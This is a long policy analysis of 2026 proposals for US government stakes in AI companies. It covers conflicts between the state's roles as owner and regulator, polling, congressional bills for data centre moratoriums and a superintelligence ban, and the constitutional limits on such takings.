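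India is an example of how a small state shareholding can create a conflict of interest. Its information technology ministry writes the country's AI rules and also distributes subsidised computing power. Government departments buy AI products from the companies that receive the subsidy. The state now expects to own 1–2% of one of those companies, Sarvam, in return for paying 40% of a computing bill of about 2.5 billion rupees. In The Indian Express' *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies*, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, points out that a government purchase from Sarvam, or a rule that held back one of its competitors, would raise the value of the state's shares.

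Huddleston and DeHaven expect the same in Washington. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owned, and a procurement office might favour that company's products. A president could describe political pressure on managers as protecting the public's investment. Antitrust authorities would face a similar conflict, since breaking up a dominant company or blocking its merger could cost the Treasury money.

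Suppose a safety regulator wants to delay a new model for six months. The company developing it is worth $1 trillion, and the delay would cut its market value by $100 billion.

| | Public owns 5% | Public owns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the public's shares before the order | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Loss if the order covers only this company | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss per American | about $15 | about $147 |

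If a regulator's delay caused a loss, it would show up in the fund's accounts the same afternoon. If the delay prevented an accident, nobody would ever know. This difference would matter even with an honest regulator if she worked for a president who had promised voters a dividend.

A fund with shares in every AI company would change the incentive. During the delay, some customers would move to competitors, whose combined value might rise by $60 billion. A fund that also held 5% of those competitors would recover $3 billion of its $5 billion loss. But if the regulator delayed every company's new models, no competitor would benefit. If the whole industry were worth $5 trillion, the same 10% fall would cost the fund $25 billion. A broad fund would thus make the government less reluctant to discipline a single company but more reluctant to adopt the industry-wide rules that most safety advocates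 want.

A 5% stake would give the government a much smaller financial interest in AI companies than it already has through the 21% federal tax on profits. If a profitable company earns $10 billion less, the Treasury loses up to $2.1 billion in tax, while a 5% shareholder's part of the remaining $7.9 billion is $395 million. Few people think the profits tax makes regulators unfit to regulate. A small change in the value of the shares could also go unnoticed among larger market swings. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government's holding in Intel fell from as much as $61 billion to roughly $41 billion in a recent selloff.

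Unlike taxes, however, shares would give the Treasury more reason to care which companies win. It taxes every profitable company, but if it owned shares in five named companies, it would lose money when a sixth overtook them. Even a small stake can be worth a lot. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. Newcomers therefore have more to fear from a small stake than the general public does.

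Supporters of a stake can fairly reply that companies already shape their regulators. The former mayor concedes in *Government AI is a terrible idea*, published in Bloomberg, that the biggest firms, with their lawyers and lobbyists, are already too likely to write the rules in their own favour, though he argues that part-ownership would make this easier still. The history Thierer recounts partly supports the reply. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only cure was to abolish it. The board owned no airlines, so its history shows that companies can capture a regulator that has no stake in them.

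### Evidence from power stations and water companies

Public ownership seems to weaken regulation when the state owns an organisation outright. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private American facilities that provide the same services under the same environmental laws. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015). Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking clean air rules, and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones. Regulators were also less likely to penalise public bodies for breaking the rules.

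Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that a private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. Regulators' threats against public bodies are also weaker, because a fine falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the environmental regulator can't threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies can seek help from politicians too. When courts ruled against the Tellico Dam, a project of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

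The findings are mixed. Earnhart and Jacobson's study of wastewater treatment, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggests that managers of publicly owned plants may respond more strongly to enforcement than private managers do.

This evidence applies to a full takeover or a centralised AI project, where the safety regulator would be supervising another government agency with powerful allies. It applies much less to a 5% stake, because OpenAI would still raise its own money, answer to private owners and lose money when fined. People who want strict AI safety rules may have reason to oppose a takeover. The political scientists James Wilson and Patricia Rachal, whom Konisky and Teodoro cite, concluded in 1977 that people who favour more regulation might do better to leave daily management in private hands.

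European telecoms are a closer comparison for partial state ownership. New phone companies have to pay the former national monopoly to connect their calls. Where the state still owned a large part of the old monopoly, regulators tended to set higher charges, which favoured it. The effect was weaker where regulators were more independent of the government.

That last finding supports Kalash's call for institutional barriers between the government's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator. The Takshashila researcher opposes state equity in general and would accept it only where strategic reasons make it unavoidable, and then on similar terms. An independent fund would hold the shares without board seats or vetoes, publish their value each year, and announce from the start when it would sell. In GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggests that the law should end public co-ownership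 after 10 or 15 years, although he admits that a later Congress could change the deadline.

These barriers reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because the president would still get the credit for the dividend. They also don't address how a government stake would affect foreign customers. Etzioni argues that once Washington owns part of American AI companies, other governments will buy stakes in their own, and American companies will find it harder to claim that they answer to no government. A stake of any size would have this effect, but perhaps only a modest one, because foreign customers learned in June that an export order could cut off their access to Anthropic's best models even though Washington owned none of the company.

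### From a share of profits to a say in decisions

Most opponents doubt that a passive stake would stay passive. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, argues that "government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction". The institute thinks Trump and Sanders are heading towards the same outcome by different routes, and it especially objects to AI companies helping to design the scheme. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund also included wage supports and other benefits, which the institute sees as the start of a permanent AI welfare state.

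"Inevitably" is too strong. The US Steel case doesn't show a stake growing into control, because the golden share gave the government control from the first day, and Singapore's fund has not taken over Anthropic. But the worry about precedent is reasonable. Mint counts 43 federal deals involving shares or warrants since the start of Trump's second term. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that these deals helped clear the way for Sanders, since the remaining dispute is about who should use the power and for what. A Republican who accepts a non-voting stake under Trump can't be sure that a Democratic Congress won't add voting rights later.

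Opponents predict that the government would neglect safety to protect the value of its shares, but also that it would sacrifice that value to political causes. These predictions are in tension. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the payment would actually be yearly) finds a similar contradiction in the bill itself, since directors who may vote against a company's financial interests would shrink the fund that is supposed to pay everyone. Both predictions could come true at different times. Politicians might defend the share price before a dividend but disregard it when a factory in a swing state was about to close. But predicting both leniency and interference makes the argument difficult to test, and opponents should say which they expect more often.

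### Surveillance and speech

Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He published his objection on X on 5 June, hours before Trump spoke warmly about public stakes. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks also blamed Altman and Amodei for frightening the public with predictions of mass job losses, and joked that he could almost support the Sanders plan as a tax on their stupidity.

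Many American conservatives oppose a central bank digital currency because the state could use it to monitor what people buy. Sacks thinks they should be more afraid of a central government AI. Such a system could watch Americans on a mass scale, rewrite history and influence policy. If it also ran public services, it could grant benefits only to people who behaved as officials wished. He compares the result to China's social credit system and says beating China would be no victory if America ended up with one too.

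Huddleston and DeHaven describe a more ordinary way this could begin. Government agencies already use commercial brokers to buy personal data they could not otherwise obtain, and a stake in an AI company might give them another way to get such data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so the records would be unusually revealing. But owning shares does not by itself entitle a shareholder to customers' conversations, and the Intel stake did not include even the usual information rights. Sacks's warning therefore applies mainly to a government that can choose a company's managers or run the models itself.

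Opponents see a similar danger to speech. Greg Lukianoff, who leads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, warned in a passage Thierer quotes that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself". NetChoice, the technology companies' association, claims that a state that controls the laboratories controls what the models produce. *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that every later administration would inherit this power over tools that people use to read and write. Thierer thinks officials would certainly be tempted to use it. He cites Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

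But keeping the companies private wouldn't prevent this. Carr did it without owning a television station, and officials already try to influence chatbots in the same way. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes a federal effort to dictate models' values through executive orders, purchasing rules and the actions of several agencies. Lukianoff's organisation, FIRE, fears that courts may decide that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output, and officials could then order private companies to make changes instead of pressing for them.

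Private ownership leaves someone outside the government with a reason to resist it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands this year, and a court later found the government's retaliation unlawful. If the government had chosen half of Anthropic's directors, the company might not have refused, and it would have been even less likely to sue. This is the strongest form of the civil-liberties argument, and it should trouble people on the left as much as Sacks's fellow conservatives. The argument is much weaker against a small, non-voting government stake.

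Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt and is no ally of Sacks or Trump, objects even to a small stake because of how the government would get it. He describes OpenAI's proposed 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, as the president "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". On this view, a president who can trade leniency for shares is no longer bound by the ordinary rules, and removing the shares' voting rights afterwards doesn't fix that. Masnick also asks how the public would ever receive the money, and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

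He is angriest with the technology investors who called the Biden administration's mild, mostly voluntary AI policies an attack on their industry but now keep quiet. Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that socialism never works, then accepted a seat on a government policy board from a president who was seeking shares in AI companies. This hypocrisy suggests that a company's consent to a government stake is weak evidence that the deal is good for anyone else, though it doesn't make the investors' earlier arguments wrong.

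### What opponents would do instead

Bloomberg thinks the public already benefits from AI through better products, medical uses and pension funds' investments, and will benefit more as companies list their shares. If AI companies pay too little to the state, he would change the tax code. Thierer also prefers broad taxes to ownership. For companies built partly with public money, the Takshashila researcher proposes government loans, or grants paid in stages as the companies meet their goals. Taxpayers would then recover their investment without the state owning the companies.

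Taxes and loans meet the demand for money better than the demand for control. On safety, Huddleston and DeHaven would start with existing laws against fraud, cybercrime and civil rights abuses, and add new rules only to fill specific gaps. They want one national framework instead of conflicting state laws, better education about AI, and limits on how the government itself uses data and AI. To address worries about data centres' electricity use, they would make it easier to build new power supply, including private grids funded by large users.

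This programme makes sense for harms that courts can identify and punish afterwards, but it offers little protection against a disaster that nobody could compensate. *Vlade naj UI urejajo, ne pa si jo lastijo* ("Governments should regulate AI, not own it"), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, also rejects public stakes but calls for companies to assess the effects of new technology before they release it. Its model is the independent agency that checks whether medicines are safe without owning the companies that make them. The commentary argues that governments acted on the ozone layer and genetically modified crops before the science was complete, and that waiting for AI to fail first could be catastrophic.

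Delo's proposal avoids the owner-regulator conflict and deals with catastrophic risk more directly than shares would. Thierer would probably reject it because it involves the kind of advance review he thinks would stop small companies from experimenting. Opponents of state ownership agree about who should own the companies but disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop them from releasing a model.

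## How parties, voters and AI companies line up

Both American parties are divided over whether the government should own AI companies or only restrain them. Among Republicans, Trump wants the government to have shares in successful companies, populists want limits on the AI industry, and free-market conservatives dislike both ideas. Most Democrats want more public control over AI. Some would get it through ownership, others through regulation, and a third group would halt part of the industry.

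### Republicans who want shares, limits or neither

Trump talks about government stakes in companies as an investor would. When conservatives called the Intel deal socialist in August 2025, he replied, "I will make deals like that for our Country all day long" (Fortune, 2025). His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that defence contractors might be next because the government is such a big customer. The same reasoning would cover any AI company that sells to the Pentagon.

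In June 2026, again pointing to Intel, Trump said he "should be a stockbroker". Axios attributes his interest in AI stakes to "a dealmaker's eye for profit" rather than populism. He has said much more about what the shares might be worth than about how the government would use any votes that came with them. A company could therefore give him most of what he seems to want by offering non-voting shares.

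The populists' complaints are closer to Sanders's. Lichtenberg reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has devoted many episodes of his *War Room* show to copyright theft, lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists. But these complaints don't amount to support for public ownership. The Republican lawmakers who took up these worries proposed restrictions to protect jobs and children, and the White House rebuffed them each time. A public stake would let Trump offer their voters a benefit from AI without accepting the restrictions.

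Some Republicans have imposed limits on data centres anyway. Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze environmental permits and grid connections for them from August while the state audited them, according to Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a commentary that strongly opposes such pauses.

Free-market conservatives reject the government stakes on principle. The Cato Institute describes them as "wrested from US companies" and cites a survey of leading finance economists, most of whom thought government shareholdings harm the companies. This camp is well represented in think tanks, but its voters are less united than they used to be. In June 2026, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country and 47% big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% big government.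 Republicans are now evenly split, although very conservative voters still see big government as the greater threat, by 11 points.

### Democrats who want to own, regulate or halt AI

Sanders has tried to distance himself from Trump and Altman since all three began talking about public stakes. In Newsday (2026), he imagines the two of them deciding to "buy off the public" with 5%, and says his plan and theirs are "two very different things". He also calls his own bill "the best that we could do at the moment", which suggests he doesn't regard half of each company as the final goal.

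The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, wants other Democrats to go further. Its essay *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) urges the party's next presidential candidates to campaign for nationalising popular targets, including AI, and to present public ownership as a way to lower the cost of living. It cites Zohran Mamdani, who won New York's mayoral election after promising city-owned grocery shops. Families buy groceries often enough to notice lower prices, but few spend much on AI, so a candidate would have to promise them a dividend or protection for their jobs instead.

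Other Democrats concentrate on rules. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, campaigned on a plan to protect workers, and Alex Bores made AI regulation a theme of his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York. Senator Ed Markey's AI Accountability Agenda includes "sharing the AI wealth" among its six priorities, according to TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). Either public shares or a tax could do that.

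The Democrats who want a halt were the quickest to make demands after the November election. The day after the vote, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on superintelligence from the first day of the new Congress. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, shared her post and added "Yes!" Sanders, who belongs to both this camp and the ownership camp, led with a moratorium rather than his fund, posting "National data center moratorium now."

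Axios reports that most of the likely Democratic presidential candidates have avoided endorsing a data centre moratorium, even though many candidates in both parties embraced such pauses this year. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, calls their caution "a big strategic error". He asks what would happen if Vice-President JD Vance backed a moratorium before any leading Democrat except Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

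### The moratorium and the superintelligence ban

Two bills would turn the demand for a halt into law. Live Trading News gives their sponsors and main terms as follows.

| | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version | S. 4214, introduced by Sanders on 25 March 2026 | S. 5493, introduced by Sanders on 23 September 2026 |
| House version | H.R. 9442, introduced by Ocasio-Cortez on 24 June, with 20 Democratic cosponsors | H.R. 10538, introduced by Casar on 24 September, with 12 Democratic cosponsors |
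| What would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that took at least 10^25 operations to train |
| When work could resume | After Congress has passed laws that meet a list of conditions | After a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules; superintelligence would stay banned |

The moratorium would apply to sites above 20 megawatts that use dense server racks or liquid cooling, and to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia is planned at 3.2 gigawatts, 160 times the 20-megawatt threshold.

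Before building could resume, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products, give communities a veto over local sites, guarantee union jobs and forbid subsidies. It would also have to prevent higher power bills and environmental harm, and ensure that workers share in the gains from AI. A public fund might help meet that last condition, so the freeze could give the industry a reason to accept a fund it would otherwise oppose. But companies still could not build until Congress had met all the other conditions.

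The superintelligence ban is harder to reconcile with public ownership. If Congress passed both the ban and the Sanders fund bill, the public would receive half of each leading laboratory just as the laboratories had to stop improving their best models, though they could apparently keep selling existing ones. That combination might still appeal to someone who cares mainly about safety.

The ban's penalties could also bring AI into public ownership, but only if a company broke the law. Policymaking staff who recklessly violated the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The company would lose its federal charter and could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets. If those assets went to the government, as forfeited property usually does, the state could own all of a laboratory's models.

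Live Trading News objects that a computing threshold bans "a number, not a capability", and that companies would get round it by splitting their training between sites or moving it abroad. The first objection is weak because legislators often regulate something they can measure in place of the danger itself, as they do with speed limits, and the bill requires the new department to adjust its threshold every year. Moving abroad is a more serious problem because an American law cannot easily stop a training run in another country. The moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, but this would not stop Chinese companies from using Chinese chips.

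### What voters say about ownership

No national poll in 2026 seems to have asked Americans directly whether the government should nationalise the AI companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) comes closest, with a question about the transfer Sanders proposes. The full report, *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), covers interviews with 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders was introducing his bill.

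Other polls asked about government ownership more generally. CNBC surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 8 and 12 July, according to Wilkins's *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*. Two earlier polls appeared within days of the Intel deal, one from Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) and one from The Washington Times (2025).

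| Poll | What it asked about | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026, without Sanders's name | A law to "require" AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund | 69% in favour | Democrats 82%, independents 77%, Republicans 59% |
| Verasight, June 2026, with Sanders's name | The same transfer | 64% in favour | Republicans 48% |
| CNBC, July 2026 | Whether it is appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies | 19% yes, 49% no, 32% undecided | Not reported |
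| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | Whether it is appropriate for government to take significant ownership of a private company | 23% yes | Not reported |
| The Washington Times, August 2025 | Government stakes of the kind Trump took in Intel | Differed by party | Republicans 83% and independents 52% in favour; Democrats 51% against |

The word "require" in the first row comes from Gizmodo's account of the question, and the rest of that column paraphrases the questions.

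Verasight found 69% support and CNBC found 19% a few weeks later, but their questions differed in several ways. Verasight asked about AI companies and named the public as the owner. CNBC asked about American companies in general and named the federal government, which in July meant Trump's administration. CNBC also recorded nearly a third of voters as undecided. People may like a "public" stake more than a "government" one, but a pollster would have to change only that word to find out.

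Verasight did run an experiment of this kind with Sanders's name. It randomly assigned people to one of the two versions. Roughly 845 people saw each, and the margin of error for each half is about four points, so the overall drop from 69% to 64% could be chance. The 11-point drop among Republicans is more likely to be real, though it is based on a few hundred answers.

Party loyalty also seems to affect opinions of the Intel deal. Just after Trump made the deal, Republicans strongly favoured it and a narrow majority of Democrats opposed it, even though Sanders supports such stakes. Ten months later, Democrats were much keener than Republicans on taking a half stake in the AI companies. The 69% support will probably fall once voters know who is sponsoring the plan and who will control the shares.

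A dividend is popular but may not be anyone's main demand. Between 3 and 8 June, Verasight gave about 1,000 adults a list of AI policies and let them choose as many as they liked. A tax combined with a dividend came first, chosen by 39.9%, while 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). A much larger share, 69%, accepted the stock transfer when Verasight asked about it on its own. The proposals differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people often agree to a single proposal that they wouldn't pick from a list.

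An advocate at the People's Policy Project commissioned the only poll that mentions full public ownership of AI, which covered Democratic voters. He reports that "far more" of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. He describes large majorities for public ownership of healthcare and the electricity grid and a slight majority for railways, but doesn't claim a majority for AI. Many Democratic voters probably have no firm view yet.

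### Voters prefer rules to shares

Verasight's respondents supported regulation more strongly than ownership, and the parties were much closer together on it. Some 81% would let the government block the release of a dangerous AI system, including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans, whereas the parties were 23 points apart on the stock transfer. Even more respondents, 89%, supported publishing safety tests.

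Voters' trust in the government is limited, though. When people were asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. But when Verasight asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and most chose neither. Republicans preferred the Trump administration's judgement over Anthropic's by 38% to 9%. The survey took place while the export controls on Anthropic's models were in force.

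The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet in February Democrats were less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which describes this as a reversal. The change probably reflects who is president more than views on regulation, and Democrats may become more confident again under a president of their own party. Their support for a public stake could also depend on who is president.

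A complete halt to AI development is less popular than the most active Democrats might hope. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans want development to slow down but very few want it to stop. Most said the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October, 64% said AI was moving too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Few thought either party would handle AI better, and 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it.

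Voters have stronger feelings about data centres. A Fox News poll cited by Axios found 70% of voters against an AI data centre in their own community. Annenberg found 49% opposed to new data centres nearby and 21% in favour. Even on Annenberg's figures, opponents outnumber supporters by more than two to one, which helps to explain why candidates in both parties have been more willing to pause construction than to promise shares.

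### After the midterms

The Democrats' victory in November gave more immediate power to the halt camp than to the ownership camp. A law creating a public stake would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, but a governor can pause construction without either. Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30, their first majority since 2011, according to Lau and colleagues. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, promised to stop all data centre approvals until the state legislature had passed protections. Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a temporary pause in Georgia, and Amy Acton called for a conditional one in Ohio.

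Goldman Sachs estimates that, from January, Democrats who want to expand or extend such pauses will run states with 45% of America's planned data centre capacity, Live Trading News reports. The bank expects the pauses to be short. But even a few months' delay would affect every company that planned to build in those states, while the federal ownership bill has not yet affected the industry.

How much voters cared is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,502 registered voters two months earlier, AI ranked last among 13 issues. The NBC question also covered data centres, which affect electricity bills, and people are more likely to say something mattered when asked about it directly. The two results are also compatible, because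 AI can influence many votes without being the main reason for most of them.

The September poll, commissioned by a new organisation that Bores launched, also found that voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. That is the principle behind the Sanders fund, but the finding equally supports creating a regulator, which Bores has campaigned for.

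The incoming leaders have given investigation priority over ownership. Lau and colleagues' summary of lawmakers' promises covers AI companies, Nvidia's chip exports, data centres and surveillance, but not public ownership. Chuck Schumer, whom Democratic senators re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised to investigate the Trump administration and Nvidia's leadership. Markey said Democrats would need "to plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. His "sharing the AI wealth" is the closest thing to a public stake in any of these leaders' published plans.

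Democrats haven't settled who would handle AI in Congress. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become speaker of the House in January, did not rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Chris Van Hollen, Schumer's defeated challenger, backed a joint committee, but Schumer hasn't said whether he does. A bill as broad as the Sanders fund would involve tax, banking, technology and defence, so any of these disputes could delay it.

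Narrower laws have better prospects. Jeffries and the departing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both support adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. She may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. But a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members. It wants to reduce AI's dangers while keeping America in the lead, which doesn't require government ownership.

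### What the companies gain from their positions

Alex Karp of Palantir has warned about nationalisation more loudly than anyone else in the industry. In March 2026 he said that if Silicon Valley threatened to take everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media, Futurism reports. By June Karp had told the technology talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". He also criticised companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, saying they might as well sign up for "Bernie Sanders' manifesto".

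Karp's advice suits his business, because Palantir, a defence contractor, benefits when AI companies cooperate with the Pentagon. His warning gives the laboratories a selfish reason to do so. He may still be right, because the Verasight poll suggests that hostility to AI companies could become support for taking their shares. Karp had also been making the argument privately for months before Sanders published his plan.

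In his two words, Musk agreed with a prediction but didn't say whether he would welcome the result. He had little to lose by agreeing, because Karp aimed his criticism largely at OpenAI, which competes with Musk's xAI. Sanders has since named xAI as a target too, so it would be a mistake to count Musk as a supporter of state ownership.

Sam Altman said soon after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic that building AGI might be better as a government project. The journalist Kevin Roose feared that the clash was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. His co-host Casey Newton thought that Altman didn't want a takeover, at least for now. He thought Altman hoped that an agreement with the government, which other AI companies might also sign, would relieve the pressure on all of them.

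Altman's private conduct supports that interpretation. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), he first proposed a government stake to the administration in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders introduced his bill. A small stake would give the government a reason to want OpenAI to succeed while leaving its managers in charge. Altman may sincerely believe that a government project would be better in principle, but his remark about one doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and so far he has offered the government a share of the proceeds.

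Anthropic had good reason to stay out of the talks about equity. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to drop its limits on military use, and a government stake would have given his administration another way to pressure the company. Dario Amodei has instead suggested that "taxes on relevant companies" could finance a universal basic income. A tax would also fall on Anthropic's competitors and would leave the founders and the trust in control of the company.

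Anthropic's preference for taxes and regulation also suits its own interests, and the public seems to suspect as much. In the Verasight poll, 43% said AI companies propose regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% believed the companies genuinely want to protect people. The public might well be just as suspicious of an offer of free shares.

Nvidia has been quicker to adapt to the new Congress than to take a position on public ownership. With Jensen Huang due to testify to House and Senate panels in early December, the company looked for lobbyists and outside lawyers with Democratic connections. It also announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are. Trump helped Huang get his job back, but Democrats will decide what Congress investigates from January.

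Fortune (2026) reported in August that traders had made large profits by buying shares in companies after the Trump administration acquired stakes in them, although market strategists warned that a Democratic Congress or the courts might challenge the deals and reverse some of the gains. These investors can favour a modest stake that signals government support and still oppose the Sanders plan, which would halve their share of each company.

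Employees who own shares would lose in the same way. The most visible demand from staff is for a slower pace. Over a thousand tech workers have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A slowdown might also reduce the value of their shares, so their position is the hardest in the industry to explain by self-interest.

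## What American law allows and what a takeover would cost

A president acting alone can sometimes negotiate a small government stake in a willing company, as Trump did with Intel. A takeover would almost always need Congress's approval. The government would usually also have to pay the owners, because the Fifth Amendment's takings clause forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The table lists the legal routes from least to most forceful.

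| Route | Who must act | What a court would ask | What the owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated purchase | The owners agree and Congress provides the money | Did Congress authorise the spending, and did officials have the power to demand these terms? | The agreed price |
| Purchase in bankruptcy | The company or its creditors file, the government bids, and a judge approves the sale | Is the sale honest, and is this the best offer? | Whatever remains after the creditors, often nothing |
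| Tax paid in shares | Congress passes a tax law | Is it really a tax? | Nothing |
| Taking with compensation | Congress authorises it | Does it serve a public use, and is the price fair? | Market value |
| Executive seizure | The president alone | Does a statute or the Constitution give the president this power? | The company back if they win, and possibly damages |

### Buying from willing owners, or out of bankruptcy

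Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it. The Intel deal met this condition because Congress had already approved the chip grants that were converted into shares. Officials have no comparable funds for an AI company. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president finance private projects, and Trump used that power for the oil industry on 22 October. But Congress provided only $1 billion for such energy projects in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. That amount would buy less than 0.1% of Anthropic.

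Courts rarely review a deal that the company has accepted. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then dismissed the case, holding that only AIG could have brought the claim. If OpenAI's managers gave the government 5% of the company under pressure, its other shareholders might also be unable to sue.

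A bankrupt company is much cheaper to buy. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and 39 days later a new company, about 60% owned by the Treasury, bought the parts worth keeping. The old shareholders got almost nothing. The judge had to decide whether the sale had a sound business reason and whether a better offer existed, and no other serious bidder had come forward.

Bankruptcy would also let the government drop some of a company's contracts. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to Amazon, Google and others, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). After an ordinary purchase, Anthropic would still have to honour them. In a bankruptcy sale, the government could keep the contracts it wanted, and the other suppliers would have to recover what they could alongside the remaining creditors. Schneier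 and Sanders's plan to nationalise the companies after a crash therefore has the simplest legal path.

### Is the Sanders tax a tax?

The Washington Examiner calls the word "tax" in the Sanders bill a euphemism for confiscation and points out that Sanders offers the owners no compensation. If the courts agreed that the transfer was confiscation, the takings clause would apply. If they treated it as a tax, the government would owe nothing, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings.

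Sanders has some good legal arguments. Congress's power to tax is very broad, and courts seldom strike down a tax for being high. The top rate of income tax reached 94% during the Second World War. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on owning shares might count as direct. The bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, which helps because in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation. Finally, the company would issue new shares, so no shareholder would have to hand any over.

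The best precedent for the other side is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme from the 1930s that made raisin growers surrender part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices high. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. Like that programme, the Sanders bill demands a particular kind of property instead of money, and nearly the same fraction of it. The Court also said in 1916 that a supposed tax could be so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation.

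Unlike the new shares, the raisins existed before the government demanded them. A court would have to decide whether halving the value of people's shares takes their property even though they keep every share. It could reasonably rule either way, but payment in shares is the bill's main legal weakness. Congress could reduce the risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay in shares. But OpenAI could never find that much cash, so it would have no real choice, and a court might take that into account.

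If the courts ruled against Sanders's bill, they would probably let the government keep the shares and order it to pay for them, as they normally do in takings cases. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the Treasury could owe roughly as much as the federal government spends in a year. The bill would be much safer for the Treasury with a clause that returned the shares if a court ordered compensation.

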